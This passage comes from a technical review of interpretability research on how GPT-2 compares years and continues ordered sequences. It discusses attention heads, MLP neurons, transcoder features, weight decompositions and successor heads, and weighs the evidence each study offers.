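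The diagonal also makes sense only as a signal to later layers. YY is a wrong ending, so a head that promoted only YY would, if anything, harm the answer through its direct path to the logits. Yet a9.h1 was one of the five components with the largest direct effects in the original search, and Faumi and Sumanathilaka also found the largest direct contributions to later years in a9.h1, MLP 9 and MLP 10, so the head must write something besides YY. It probably promotes the year after YY as well, since it is also a successor head, which turns an item of an ordered sequence into the next one.

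Faumi and Sumanathilaka call a9.h1 a "comparison head", but their evidence doesn't show that it compares years. They show that it attends to the start year and that its output favours later years. A head that promoted only YY+1 would do both without comparing anything.

### MLPs 8 to 11

The heatmaps of MLPs 9 and 10 look quite different from those of the heads. In the row for the start year 41, the promoted endings begin at 42 and continue to the right. In the next row, they begin at 43. The promoted area therefore fills the triangle above the diagonal, and Hanna and colleagues take this upper-triangular pattern as the mark of a greater-than comparison. Because the boundary moves with the start year, the MLPs' output has to depend on that year. An MLP that promoted the same late years in every row would produce vertical bands instead.

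The pattern does not show how an MLP arrives at its output, because an MLP that had memorised a list of later years for every start year would produce the same heatmap. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit could work as such a lookup table.

They also measured each MLP's direct and indirect effects on the answer. They measured the direct effect by patching the MLP's path to the logits with the 01-dataset, and the indirect effect by patching its paths through the circuit's later MLPs.

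| Component | Pattern in the logit lens | Loss from patching the direct path | Loss from patching the indirect paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | Diagonal | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | Upper triangle | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | Upper triangle | 56% | 16% |
| MLP 11 | Roughly the first 50 years after YY | not given | none possible |

It is unclear whether these losses are percentages of the original score or percentage points. The two figures for an MLP may not add up to its total effect, because later MLPs may partly compensate for one change or amplify another. Still, their relative sizes show that MLP 8 works mostly through later layers, MLP 9 works about equally through later layers and directly on the logits, and MLP 10 mostly changes the logits directly. Position explains some of this trend, since an earlier MLP has more layers after it that can use its output.

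#### MLP 8

MLP 8's heatmap has no upper triangle, so there is no sign that it promotes the later years itself. Its small direct effect is consistent with this. Its role for the later MLPs is less clear. It might strengthen the year signal from the heads, or convert it into a form that MLPs 9 and 10 can use more easily. The logit lens cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the useful part of MLP 8's output may lie in directions that barely affect the logits.

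Later summaries sometimes omit this distinction. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) groups MLPs 8 to 11 as the "Greater-Than Computer" and describes all four as directly promoting the years above YY. That description fits MLPs 9 and 10 well and MLP 11 with a qualification, but it does not fit MLP 8.

#### MLPs 9 and 10

MLP 9 is the first component whose output clearly favours the later years. Its direct and indirect effects are similar in size, so it contributes directly to the answer and supplies input that MLPs 10 and 11 use. MLP 10 has by far the largest direct effect of the three MLPs with published figures, so Hanna and colleagues chose it for their study of single neurons.

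MLPs 9 and 10 do overlapping work. Hanna and colleagues describe MLPs 9, 10 and 11 as computing greater-than together, in steps. The MLPs' heatmaps overlap and patching indirect paths lowers performance, which supports this description, but the experiments don't identify a separate step for each MLP.

#### MLP 11

MLP 11 can affect the answer only directly, because no layer follows it. It too promotes years after the start year, but only about the first 50. Hanna and colleagues suggest that it sets a maximum duration for the event. This limit matters only for start years below about 49, because the two-digit endings stop at 99. It also can't fully explain why GPT-2's probabilities start to fall 15 to 20 years after the start year. Other components must contribute to that decline, or MLP 11 must promote the nearest years more strongly than the rest of its range.

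### How the parts feed one another

Chen and colleagues also tested the connections that path patching had found into MLPs 8 to 11. They ranked everything that feeds each MLP at the last position. The ranks below again leave out the embedding and the first-layer components.

| Receiving MLP | Typical rank of the circuit components that feed it |
|---|---|
| MLP 8 | a5.h5: 2, a7.h10: 7, a6.h9: 10, a8.h11: 17, a5.h1: 18, a8.h8: 31 |
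| MLP 9 | MLP 8: 1, a9.h1: 3.5 |
| MLP 10 | MLP 8: 2, MLP 9: 2 |
| MLP 11 | MLP 10: 3, MLP 9: 4, MLP 8: 27 |

The links between neighbouring MLPs are the strongest. MLP 8 is the largest single contributor to MLP 9, even when the ranking includes the first-layer components. This agrees with the large indirect effect that Hanna and colleagues measured for MLP 8, and suggests that much of that effect passes through MLP 9.

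The ranks of the heads that feed MLP 8 vary more widely. Chen and colleagues count MLP 8's reliance on these six heads as confirmed because the best of them, a5.h5, ranks second out of 60 components. That is better than chance, since the best of six components picked at random would rank about 9th on average. But it is little evidence about the other five heads, and one of them, a8.h8, ranks in the lower half.

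Path patching found the link from MLP 8 to MLP 11 to be important, but Chen and colleagues rank it 27th. Both results could be correct, because path patching measures a connection's effect on the answer, whereas Chen and colleagues measure how much one component contributes to another's input. A connection with a low rank may still be important, since a small contribution may carry exactly the information that the next MLP uses, while a large one may be the same for every start year.

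Hanna and colleagues also tested other circuits of similar size in similar parts of the model. Circuits that shared no heads or no MLPs with the original performed very poorly, because they had no complete path from the start year to the logits. Once a circuit had at least one complete path, each further component from the original improved performance, and the MLPs made the biggest difference. They report this without figures. One would expect this pattern if several heads carry much the same information about the start year, so that losing one does limited damage, while the MLPs that use this information to favor later years are harder to replace.

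## Neurons and learned features inside the MLPs

MLPs 9 and 10 favour endings above the start year, and this boundary moves with the start year. Hanna and colleagues looked at individual neurons in MLP 10 to see how an MLP produces such an output. Other researchers have since described the MLPs using units that they trained or calculated to be easier to interpret than neurons.

### The neurons of MLP 10

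MLP 10 has 3,072 neurons, and each affects the scores in a simple way. Let *a_i(s)* be the activation of neuron *i* when the start year is *s*, *w_i* the neuron's fixed output vector, and *u_t* the unembedding column for the ending *t*. If we leave out the final normalisation, the neuron adds this amount to the score of *t*:

$$\text{contribution}_i(s, t) = a_i(s)\,(w_i \cdot u_t)$$

The first factor depends only on the prompt, and the second depends only on the ending.

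Hanna and colleagues patched each neuron's direct path to the logits with the 01-dataset, one at a time, and recorded the change in probability difference. The change was close to zero for most neurons. The few that mattered have different heatmaps. The fourth most important neuron promotes later endings whatever the start year. The third contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 and has a distinct pattern for the rest. The tenth lowers the scores of all endings when the start year falls in roughly the last ten years of the century, where few correct endings remain. Lowering all the scores equally would not change how correct endings compare with wrong ones, so this neuron must either lower some endings more than others or matter because it moves probability to other tokens.

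None of these neurons compares years by itself, but when Hanna and colleagues added up the heatmaps of the top 10, the sum roughly reproduced the upper triangle that the whole MLP produces. The top 100 and top 200, which is still less than 7% of the layer, gave sharper versions in which the score rises consistently between YY and YY+1. Patching the top 10 together changed the scores by the sum of their ten separate effects. The researchers report that the other MLPs in the circuit also spread the comparison over many neurons.

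The evidence for these sums is a set of heatmaps without scores, so it is unclear how much of MLP 10's contribution comes from the top 10 neurons. The ranking also covers only direct effects and would miss a neuron that works through MLP 11. Patching with 01 detects only neurons that respond to the start year, so the fourth neuron's activation must vary somewhat, although its pattern looks much the same for every start year.

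### Why a single neuron cannot compare

A neuron's activation can scale or reverse its pattern over the endings, but it cannot change the pattern's shape. Every row of the neuron's heatmap is therefore a multiple of the same row, which makes the heatmap a rank-one matrix. Greater-than requires a boundary between 32 and 33 when the start year is 32, and between 33 and 34 when it is 33. A single neuron cannot produce both boundaries, because scaling a row does not move its boundary.

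This argument is about the shape of the output. A single neuron could still get a perfect probability difference by always making the model predict 99.

A few neurons together can produce a moving boundary. Suppose that the only start years are 31 to 34 and the only endings are 32 to 35. Neuron A has activation 1 for the start years 32, 33 and 34 and lowers the score of 32 by one point. Neuron B has activation 1 for 33 and 34 and lowers the score of 33. Neuron C has activation 1 for 34 only and lowers the score of 34. Their contributions add up to a staircase:

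| Start year | Active neurons | Score of 32 | Score of 33 | Score of 34 | Score of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | A | -1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 33 | A, B | -1 | -1 | 0 | 0 |
| 34 | A, B, C | -1 | -1 | -1 | 0 |

In each row, the wrong endings score one point less than the right ones. Only these differences matter, because adding the same amount to every score in a row leaves the endings' relative probabilities unchanged. With fewer neurons, the steps get coarser. A single neuron that is active for start years 33 and 34 and lowers the scores of endings 32 and 33 would work for start years 31 and 33. But it would not lower the wrong ending 32 for start year 32, or the wrong ending 34 for start year 34.

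The same reasoning works for a whole century. Take an *n* by *n* table with ones on and above the diagonal and zeros below it. The inverse of this table has ones on the diagonal and minus ones immediately above it, and from this one can derive the table's singular values, which measure the sizes of the rank-one pieces that best make it up:

$$\sigma_k = \frac{1}{2\sin\!\left(\dfrac{(2k-1)\pi}{4n+2}\right)}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, n$$

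The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries, *n*(*n*+1)/2. For *n* = 2, the formula gives singular values of 1.618 and 0.618, and their squares add up to 3, the number of ones in the table. The best approximation with *k* rank-one pieces accounts for the *k* largest of these squares. For *n* = 100, the first singular value is about 64.0, and its square is about 81% of the total of 5,050.

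That figure makes a single neuron look better than it is. Much of the squared magnitude comes from each row's average level, which doesn't affect how the endings compare. Subtracting each row's average first gives a fairer measure.

| Rank-one pieces | Share of the triangle of ones | Share after subtracting each row's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 61% |
| 2 | 90% | 76% |
| 10 | 98% | 94% |
| 24 | 99% | 98% |

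After this subtraction, the best single piece has a pattern that rises smoothly from the earliest ending to the latest, and it activates most strongly for start years in the middle of the century. The fourth most important neuron, which always promotes later endings, behaves roughly this way.

The missing few per cent are mostly near the boundary. With ten ideal pieces, the step from wrong to right endings spreads over roughly a decade, and each additional piece makes it steeper. This fits the rough triangle that Hanna and colleagues got from 10 neurons and the sharper ones from 100 and 200. The percentages are upper limits, because GPT-2 learned its neurons to predict all kinds of text and there is no reason for them to match the ideal pieces. Other layers also contribute, and GPT-2's preference declines for distant years, so the table MLP 10 needs to produce is not exactly a triangle of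 ones.

### Removing many neurons at once

Most neurons of MLP 10 matter little individually, but deleting many MLP neurons at once badly damages GPT-2's performance on the year task. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tests deletion levels of 30%, 50% and 70%, and measures the average logit of the right endings minus the average logit of the wrong ones. Deleting 30% of the neurons at random reduced this difference by 85.3%, to 0.421, and left accuracy at 33.8%. At 50% and 70% the difference became negative, meaning that wrong endings had higher logits on average. Choosing the neurons by magnitude was worse, with a negative difference at every level and an accuracy of at most 0.2%.

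These results are compatible with the single-neuron tests. Patching one neuron's direct path leaves the rest of the model intact, whereas deleting neurons removes everything they do, including work that has nothing to do with comparing years. The reversal is harder to explain. One possibility is that the surviving attention heads still promote YY itself, which is a wrong ending, while the damaged MLPs no longer raise the later years. (The paper attributes a list of six heads to the original study, but only a0.h1 and a9.h1 appear in any version of that circuit. The error does not affect the neuron results.)

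*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a search for the nodes that GPT-2 needs on the task. The search kept a large MLP 0, nothing in layers 2 to 5, and nodes in layers 8 to 11. This matches the original circuit in the late layers but leaves out MLPs 2 and 3 and the two heads of layer 5, all of which path patching had found. This result suggests that much of the information about the start year can pass from the first layer to the late ones with little processing in between.

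### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

It is hard to explain a model neuron by neuron because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A neuron that helps predict years may also be active in text about something else, and a single concept may involve many neurons. Researchers therefore train additional networks to re-express a model's activations as units that ideally have one meaning each.

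A sparse autoencoder is a network with one wide hidden layer. It takes an activation vector *x* from the model and tries to reproduce that same vector while using few of its hidden units:

$$z = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each hidden unit, called a feature, has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature activates on a given input, and a decoder vector, which the network multiplies by that activation and adds to its output. The second term of the loss penalises activation, so most features are zero most of the time. A larger *λ* makes the description sparser but less accurate.

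A transcoder has the same structure and a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained it to take an MLP's input and reproduce that MLP's output:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert \operatorname{MLP}(x) - \operatorname{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

A sparse autoencoder therefore describes what is present at one point in the model, while a transcoder imitates a step of the computation. To follow a feature of a sparse autoencoder through an MLP, a researcher has to account for thousands of neurons and their non-linear functions, and the answer may be different for the next prompt. With transcoders, the contribution of feature *i* in one layer to feature *j* in a later layer at the same position is a product of two simple factors:

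$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Here *d_i* is the first feature's decoder vector and *e_j* is the second feature's encoder vector. The activation *z_i* depends on the prompt, but the dot product is the same for every prompt. Multiplying an encoder vector by the token embeddings shows which tokens would directly activate the feature, a result Dunefsky and colleagues call a de-embedding. For one feature of MLP 0, the top tokens were endings of mostly Polish surnames, such as "owsky" and "kowski".

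Training for sparsity does not guarantee that a feature has a clear meaning. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random transcoder features and 50 sparse autoencoder features from another model, Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They found an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

Like a neuron, a transcoder feature multiplies one activation by one fixed output vector. Its direct effect on the endings is therefore a rank-one table, so no single feature can compare years either. If transcoders describe MLP 10 more compactly, it must be because their features divide its computation into better-chosen pieces.

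### Features for ranges of years

Dunefsky and colleagues first traced the features that matter on a single prompt about a war. The trace led to features of MLP 10, which received their input from earlier features through head a9.h1, consistent with the original circuit. The team then used all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and selected the MLP 10 features whose activations varied most between start years.

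The MLP 0 features with the strongest connections to these features through a9.h1 had two-digit numbers as their top de-embedding tokens. The same was true when the connections were calculated from the weights alone, without any prompt. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the vocabulary has over 50,000 tokens and only 100 two-digit numbers. The result is good evidence that this path carries the start year in general, not only in prompts about wars.

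For the three features with the highest variance, the researchers plotted which start years activate the feature and which endings it promotes. Each feature responded most to start years in a certain range, raised the scores of years after that range, and lowered the scores of years before it. Each feature thus covers one block of the staircase, and a handful of them, one for each part of the century, would approximately compare the end year with the start year.

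To test whether features describe the layer more compactly than neurons, Dunefsky and colleagues ranked both by how much their activations varied. They kept the top *k* units, set all the others in the layer to zero, and measured the probability difference for *k* from 1 to 100. The transcoder did better than the neurons with fewer than 24 units. A few features recovered most of the full model's performance, and many more neurons were needed to match them. Even with every feature active, the transcoder did not recover the full model's performance completely.

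The advantage may partly come from ranking units by variance, which measures how much a unit's activation changes between prompts. A neuron can vary a great deal without affecting the scores of years. Hanna and colleagues had ranked neurons by their effect on the answer, and their top 10 or 20 might have performed better. Setting neurons to zero also removes whatever they contribute equally on every prompt, which patching with 01 leaves in place. And a transcoder has far more features than the MLP has neurons, so there are more candidates to choose from.

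The transcoder's performance dropped sharply at *k* = 24. Dunefsky and colleagues traced the drop to feature 5315, which has the 24th-highest variance, and also plotted performance without it. The feature raises the scores of all two-digit endings about equally, which they suggest might explain why it hurts performance.

An equal increase cannot fully explain the damage, because it would leave the balance between right and wrong endings unchanged and would mostly take probability from tokens that are not two-digit numbers. If anything, this should increase a positive probability difference. The feature might also add a large vector to the residual stream, so that the final normalisation shrinks all other contributions, or it might disturb MLP 11. In the full transcoder, other features may cancel this effect. Whatever the cause, a set of features chosen for their variance can include some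 that work properly only alongside features outside the set.

### Cross-layer transcoders

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability research company Goodfire, applies a more elaborate tool, the cross-layer transcoder, to the same task. Each transcoder feature reads the input of the MLP at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. A single feature can therefore represent a computation that several MLPs carry out together, which may suit a task where MLPs 8 to 11 work closely together.

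Goodfire trained its cross-layer transcoder on 100 million tokens of web text. The transcoder has 49,152 features per layer, or 589,824 in all, with an average of 79 active at a time. Goodfire reports a token accuracy of 59%, presumably the share of tokens for which GPT-2's prediction stays the same when the transcoder replaces all the MLPs. For the year task, Goodfire avoided this loss of accuracy by adding back the part of each MLP's output that the features failed to reproduce. So the features describe only part of the computation, and there is no figure for how much of the preference for later years depends on the corrections.

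The researchers selected features with a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten highest-scoring next tokens, they took the 16 features that contributed most to its score. For each selected feature, they drew a heatmap from about 100 prompts with different start years and collected the texts from a general corpus that activate it most. They then picked out features with clear or interesting interpretations.

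| Feature | Start years that activate it | Endings it promotes | Texts that activate it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 425104 | All, with little variation | Above 12, most strongly above 60 | Larger years in passages full of dates |
| 407684 | All, with little variation | Above about 15 | Just before the largest number in a series of years, prices or measurements |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | From 10 to about 30 | Just before larger numbers in a sequence |
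| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 | Before values under 30 in dates, timestamps and other text |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low numbers | Before numbers under 31 |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even numbers | Between two opposites, such as "pros and cons" |
| 456115 | Not given | Multiples of 5 | Mostly punctuation near the token 5 |

The first two features are the most influential kind. They favour large numbers regardless of the start year, so feature 425104 still promotes 62 when the war began in 1790. This matters little when the start year is 11, because a fixed preference for numbers above 12 or 15 gives nearly the right answer, so it is unsurprising that a selection based on 1711 finds such features. A selection based on a start year of 60 might have found features with higher boundaries.

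The scoring method probably matters too. Patching with 01 measures only effects that depend on the start year, whereas Goodfire scored each feature by its whole contribution to a likely ending, including any part that is the same for every start year. This difference alone could explain why Goodfire's top features depend less on the start year than the top neurons do.

Goodfire regards feature 402486 as seemingly incorrect for the task because it favours small numbers, but the feature may be useful. GPT-2's probabilities fall 15 to 20 years after the start year, so with a start year of 11 the likely endings are mostly below 31. A feature that raises low numbers and suppresses high ones would help produce this decline. Feature 461858 could do the same, since it suppresses endings above about 30. Neither result shows that the model prefers endings before the start year.

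The features for even numbers and multiples of 5 also concern which later year GPT-2 prefers. The probability difference and the cutoff sharpness would show little of this preference. Another feature, 475549, responds mainly to start years that end in 1 and promotes completions that end in 2. Goodfire compares such features with heuristics that other researchers found in a larger model's addition circuits.

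The parity feature, 399423, ranked sixth of 146 for the ending 20. Because it activates most strongly between pairs such as "right or wrong", Goodfire proposes that it represents opposition in general, with even numbers as the opposite of odd ones. A heatmap and a list of texts are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Suppressing the feature would test whether the model becomes worse at both completing pairs of opposites and choosing even endings, but the replication reports no such experiments.

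#### Heatmaps and texts that disagree

For several features, the heatmap and the most activating texts seem to describe different things. The texts for feature 425104 suggest that it responds to the largest year in a sequence, which depends on the other years in the text, but its heatmap hardly depends on the start year. Feature 349410 activates for only one start year in the war prompts but before many small numbers elsewhere. Goodfire says the reason is unclear. It suggests that heatmaps may miss how features interact, or that a method designed for neurons may not work properly for features that write to several layers.

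The rank argument explains most of what was puzzling about feature 425104. A cross-layer feature writes several vectors, but one activation scales them all, so its heatmap can have only one pattern. The boundary in that pattern cannot move with the start year, whatever the texts look like. The texts show when the feature activates, and in every war prompt the next year should be the largest so far. A feature that responds to this situation would activate about equally for every start year and produce the same row each time, which is roughly what the heatmap shows. Other features would have to supply the information about how large the next year should be.

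Goodfire's caption for the three neurons from the original study describes each as showing clear greater-than behaviour. But Hanna and colleagues state that no individual neuron computes greater-than, and none could.

The heatmap and the texts for feature 349410 cover different inputs. The heatmap comes from about 100 prompts that differ in one token, while the texts come from a large and varied corpus. A feature can respond only to 11 in one sentence template and still respond to other cues in timestamps or forum posts. A narrow heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the feature is a special rule for the year 11.

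### Splitting the weights

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, get their units from the model's weights without training a separate network. They approximate a weight matrix *W* by the product of two matrices, *A* and *B*, that consist largely of zeros. When *W* is the output matrix of an MLP and *h* the vector of its 3,072 neuron activations:

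$$hW \approx hAB = \sum_i (h \cdot A_i)\,B_i$$

where *A_i* is a column of *A* and *B_i* a row of *B*. Each unit adds up the weighted activations of some neurons and writes the result to some of the stream's 768 dimensions. It too has a single activation and a fixed output vector, so the limit on single neurons applies again.

To see what such units respond to on the year task, Yan and colleagues split the output matrices of all 12 MLPs into 9,208 units and ranked them by how much they were estimated to raise the scores of right endings over wrong ones. For each of the two highest-ranked units in layers 6, 8 and 10, they collected the 20 passages that activated it most strongly from a sample of 2,048 tokens of Wikipedia text. A language model, GPT-5.5, then summarised what the passages had in common. Four of the six units were labelled as relating to numbers, quantities or measurements, and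 the other two to punctuation and species names.

This audit only weakly supports a number-specific mechanism. Many of the published excerpts seem to come from text about lobsters, with carapace lengths, depths in metres, and years in which naturalists named species. Numbers are common in such text, so even irrelevant units might get labels about numbers. The audit includes no comparison with low-ranked units to test this. The label for species names may also reflect the sample more than the unit. The six units rank only between 32nd and 129th overall. The best unit in layers 6, 8 and 10 ranks 32nd, so the 31 units above it are all in other layers, and the audit does not cover them.

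The method's main advantage is that it needs much less text than a transcoder. Yan and colleagues used 16,384 tokens to replace the output matrix of MLP 8, compared with about 2 million for a transcoder of similar accuracy. In one test on the year task, they set all unselected units to zero and counted the connections needed to keep the full preference for correct endings. A sparser and less accurate version of their method needed 12,303 connections, and the transcoder needed 184,320.

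The second figure corresponds to just 48 transcoder features, because each has 3,840 connections. The transcoder's description is therefore short when measured in features but long when measured in connections. When Yan and colleagues used the transcoder in the normal way, to replace the whole MLP, the results were more mixed, and it was competitive in several comparisons.

### How much depends on the tool

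All these methods divide the same total into rank-one pieces, and such a division is never unique. Suppose that a table *P* lists the activation of every unit for every start year, and a table *Q* lists the score each unit gives to every ending. Their product is the layer's whole heatmap. For any invertible matrix *R*:

$$PQ = (PR)(R^{-1}Q)$$

The units on the right-hand side are different, but their combined output is exactly the same, so an accurate method should reproduce the upper triangle whatever units it uses. Finding the triangle again confirms what the layer does but does not show that GPT-2 uses those particular units.

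As a control, Yan and colleagues rewrote MLP 8's output matrix exactly, using a random set of directions, and then ranked and removed the resulting units as before. The procedure still produced circuits, though they needed more connections than circuits built from the sparse units. Finding a subset of units that does the task therefore does not by itself show that those units are meaningful. Yan and colleagues also warn that their own units can depend on the text sample, the starting point and the chosen sparsity.

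Neurons are more clearly part of the model than transcoder features are, because GPT-2 applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately. Transcoder features are approximations, shaped partly by the penalty on activation. This penalty favors features that are inactive on most inputs, so training may split a gradual response to the start year into features for separate ranges. This may have produced some of the narrow features that Goodfire found. The company notes that these features look more like special-case lookups than the neurons do.

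The studies probably describe one mechanism, though the individual units partly reflect the tools used to find them. The neuron and transcoder studies both find that a9.h1 supplies information about the start year, and that MLP 10 combines many partial preferences, each with a fixed pattern over the endings. Dunefsky and colleagues' range features most clearly explain how these preferences could add up to a comparison, and their test with a limited number of units gives that explanation some causal support. Goodfire's features add plausible details about which later year GPT-2 favors, but the evidence for them is only correlational and starts from one prompt. The weight decomposition has so far revealed little about the mechanism.

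Two experiments would help show how real the range features are. Researchers could train several transcoders from different random initializations and check whether the same ranges reappear. They could also subtract one feature's contribution from the output of the original MLP 10. If the feature covers the start years 30 to 50, for example, GPT-2's answers should get worse for those years and stay almost the same for the rest.

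## Attention heads that continue numbers, days and months

A model can do well on the year task by broadly preferring later numbers, since 67 two-digit endings are valid for a war that began in 1732. But only one month can follow "January, February", and to continue such a sequence the model must have learned the order of words whose spelling doesn't indicate it. In GPT-2, the attention head a9.h1 contributes to both tasks.

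### How to recognise a successor head

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for attention heads that turn an item of an ordered sequence into the next one. They set aside the question of where a head attends and used the model's weights to calculate what it would write if it attended to a given token *t*:

$$\text{scores}(t) = W_U\, W_{OV}\, \operatorname{MLP}_0(W_E\, e_t)$$

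Here *e_t* selects the token, *W_E* is the embedding matrix, *W_OV* is the product of the head's output and value matrices, and *W_U* is the unembedding matrix. Layer normalisation is again left out. For "Monday", the calculation has four steps:

1. *W_E* looks up the embedding of "Monday".
2. MLP 0 transforms this embedding, as it would at the token's own position in a prompt.
3. *W_OV* turns the result into the vector that the head would add to the stream when attending to "Monday".
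4. *W_U* converts that vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

If "Tuesday" scores higher than the other candidates, the head has incremented "Monday". A head's successor score is the share of ordinal tokens it increments correctly. A head that correctly incremented every day except Sunday would score 6/7, or 86%, on the days of the week. The test covers eight families of tokens: numerals, number words, ordinal words such as "first", days, abbreviated days, months, abbreviated months and letters.

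Gould and colleagues found successor heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including members of the GPT-2 and Llama-2 families and of Pythia, a series of open models from the research group EleutherAI. GPT-2 Large, a bigger version of GPT-2, does not have one.

A head could have a high successor score but never attend to days or numbers, or its output could be too small to matter. Ameisen and Batson (2024) checked for this in an 18-layer model, reporting their results in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal research notes from the AI company Anthropic. They calculated scores in much the same way, starting from the stream after the first MLP because a token's representation changes sharply there. The best head mapped about 80% of ordinal tokens to their successors, and the second best about 60%.

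Ameisen and Batson then ran the model on whole sequences, replaced each head's output with its average, and measured how much the score of the correct next item fell. The three heads with the highest successor scores ranked first, third and fifth by the size of this drop, so the weights alone were enough to find heads that the model uses. The heads ranked second and fourth had low successor scores and sit much earlier, in layers 3 and 5. They may help the later heads find the right item, or they may act through MLPs. Attribution, a faster approximate method, agreed poorly with the other results. Ameisen and Batson ask readers to treat these results as preliminary.

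*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) splits the attention layers of Pythia-160M into many smaller units and finds successor behaviour among them. This makes it less likely that successor heads are just a product of studying attention one head at a time.

### Ordinary text and the bias towards later items

A successor head does more than continue sequences. Gould and colleagues examined natural text in which the successor head in Pythia-1.4B helped the model predict the next token, and found four recognisable behaviours: succession, completing acronyms, copying an earlier token, and predicting a number greater than an earlier one. On numbered lists, where the correct continuation is the next number, the head helped in all 64 examples.

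The greater-than behaviour probably comes from a bias in the head's output. Successor heads promote the next item in a sequence, but they also score the items after it above the items before the input. Given "32", for example, they promote "33" most but score "34" and "35" higher than "30" and "31". Gould and colleagues call this a greater-than bias. Ameisen and Batson saw the same asymmetry in their 18-layer model, where the best head nearly always suppressed earlier items in a list, while items beyond the successor were among those with the next-highest scores.

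This bias would help on the year task. For the start year 32, an ideal successor head would raise only 33, one of the 67 valid endings, and the rest of the model would have to separate the other valid endings from the invalid ones. A biased head already separates later years from earlier ones, though less evenly than an MLP with an upper-triangular pattern. The bias may exist because lists and ranges in ordinary text often skip ahead and less often go back, so favoring later numbers would make prediction errors smaller, but this explanation has not been tested.

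The outputs also include the next item from other kinds of sequence. In the 18-layer model, the best head mapped "1" mostly to "2", but also to "two", "second" and "February". Both studies suggest that these models represent an item's place in a sequence partly separately from the type of sequence.

### A shared circuit in GPT-2

Continuing a sequence requires detecting it and finding its latest item, in addition to a head that can increment a token. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, looked for the whole circuit that GPT-2 uses to continue numerals, number words and months. Each prompt mixes four items with other words, as in this shortened example: "Kyle born in February. Anthony born in March. Madison born in". The items ran from 1 to 12 so that numbers and months would be comparable. Each task had 1,536 prompts, all of which GPT-2 already answered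 well.

Lan and colleagues started with the full model and worked backwards from the last layer, replacing one component at a time with its average activation on other prompts. These prompts contained random items of the same type, such as "8 1 4" instead of "1 2 3". If performance stayed above 80% of the original, they left the component replaced. They then went through the surviving components from the first layer to the last, and kept alternating directions until they could replace no more. Finally, they used path patching to find the edges between the remaining components.

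The performance measure was the logit of the correct next item minus the logit of the last item in the prompt. For "1 2 3", this is the logit of "4" minus the logit of "3". The measure leaves out "5" and "6", so a component that raised the logits of all numbers above 3 equally would look as important as one that raised only the logit of "4".

The table shows how much performance drops when each important component is removed. In each cell, the first number is the drop when the component is removed from the combined circuit for the three tasks, with the rest of the model already ablated, and the second is the drop when it is removed from the full model.

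| Component | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0.h1 | 44% / 5% | 79% / 92% | 52% / 30% |
| a1.h5 | 28% / 14% | 19% / 38% | not in circuit / 13% |
| a4.h4 | 33% / 13% | 34% / 52% | 73% / 54% |
| a7.h11 | 42% / 47% | 45% / 62% | 45% / 47% |
| a9.h1 | 35% / 9% | 28% / 30% | 43% / 44% |
| MLP 9 | not given / 71% | not given / 84% | not given / 84% |

The paper's text gives MLP 9's loss as more than 90%, which does not match its table. On numerals, several heads matter much less in the full model than in the circuit. Lan and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has backup routes for numerals, which take over when a main component fails.

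#### What each head does

Lan and colleagues inferred the heads' roles mostly from where they attend. In head a1.h5, items attend to earlier items of the same type, such as numbers to numbers and months to months. When a prompt had its months in order but its numbers shuffled, the months in head a4.h4 attended to earlier months, but the numbers did not attend to earlier numbers. This suggests that a4.h4 responds to neighbouring items in the right order.

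Head a7.h11 moves this information to the last position and attends more to recent items than to early ones. Head a9.h1 attends almost entirely to the latest item. MLP 9 then contributes most to the answer. Head a0.h1 responds to repeated tokens in general, and the prompts repeat the same words around each item, so its large effect may have little to do with sequences.

Attention patterns alone do not show what information a head passes on, but the circuit's edges run from a1.h5 and a4.h4 to a7.h11, and from a7.h11 to a9.h1, as they should if this account is right.

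#### How much the three tasks share

Eight heads belong to the circuits for all three tasks. The numerals circuit has 14 heads, and all but one of them also appear in the larger circuit for number words. But the circuits are not interchangeable:

| Circuit | Score on numerals | Score on number words | Score on months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
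| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Wang and colleagues' circuit for names | -7% | -16% | -9% |

All scores are relative to the full model. The last row is a control. Its circuit has all 12 MLPs and 26 heads and still fails completely, so the sequence circuits' scores do not come merely from leaving a large part of GPT-2 intact. Sharing between the sequence circuits is uneven. The numerals circuit continues months better than the full model does, while the months circuit loses more than half of the model's performance on numerals. Months may be easier because a list of months has one natural continuation, while a list of numbers often has several.

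### The double role of a9.h1

Lan and colleagues used a variant of the successor score to measure what a9.h1 writes, counting a success when the next item was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens. On the numerals from 1 to 97, a9.h1 scored 87%, the highest of all heads, against an average of 3%. On number words it scored 91%. These figures are not comparable with the 80% that Ameisen and Batson report for their best head, because that head had to rank the successor first among the ordinal tokens.

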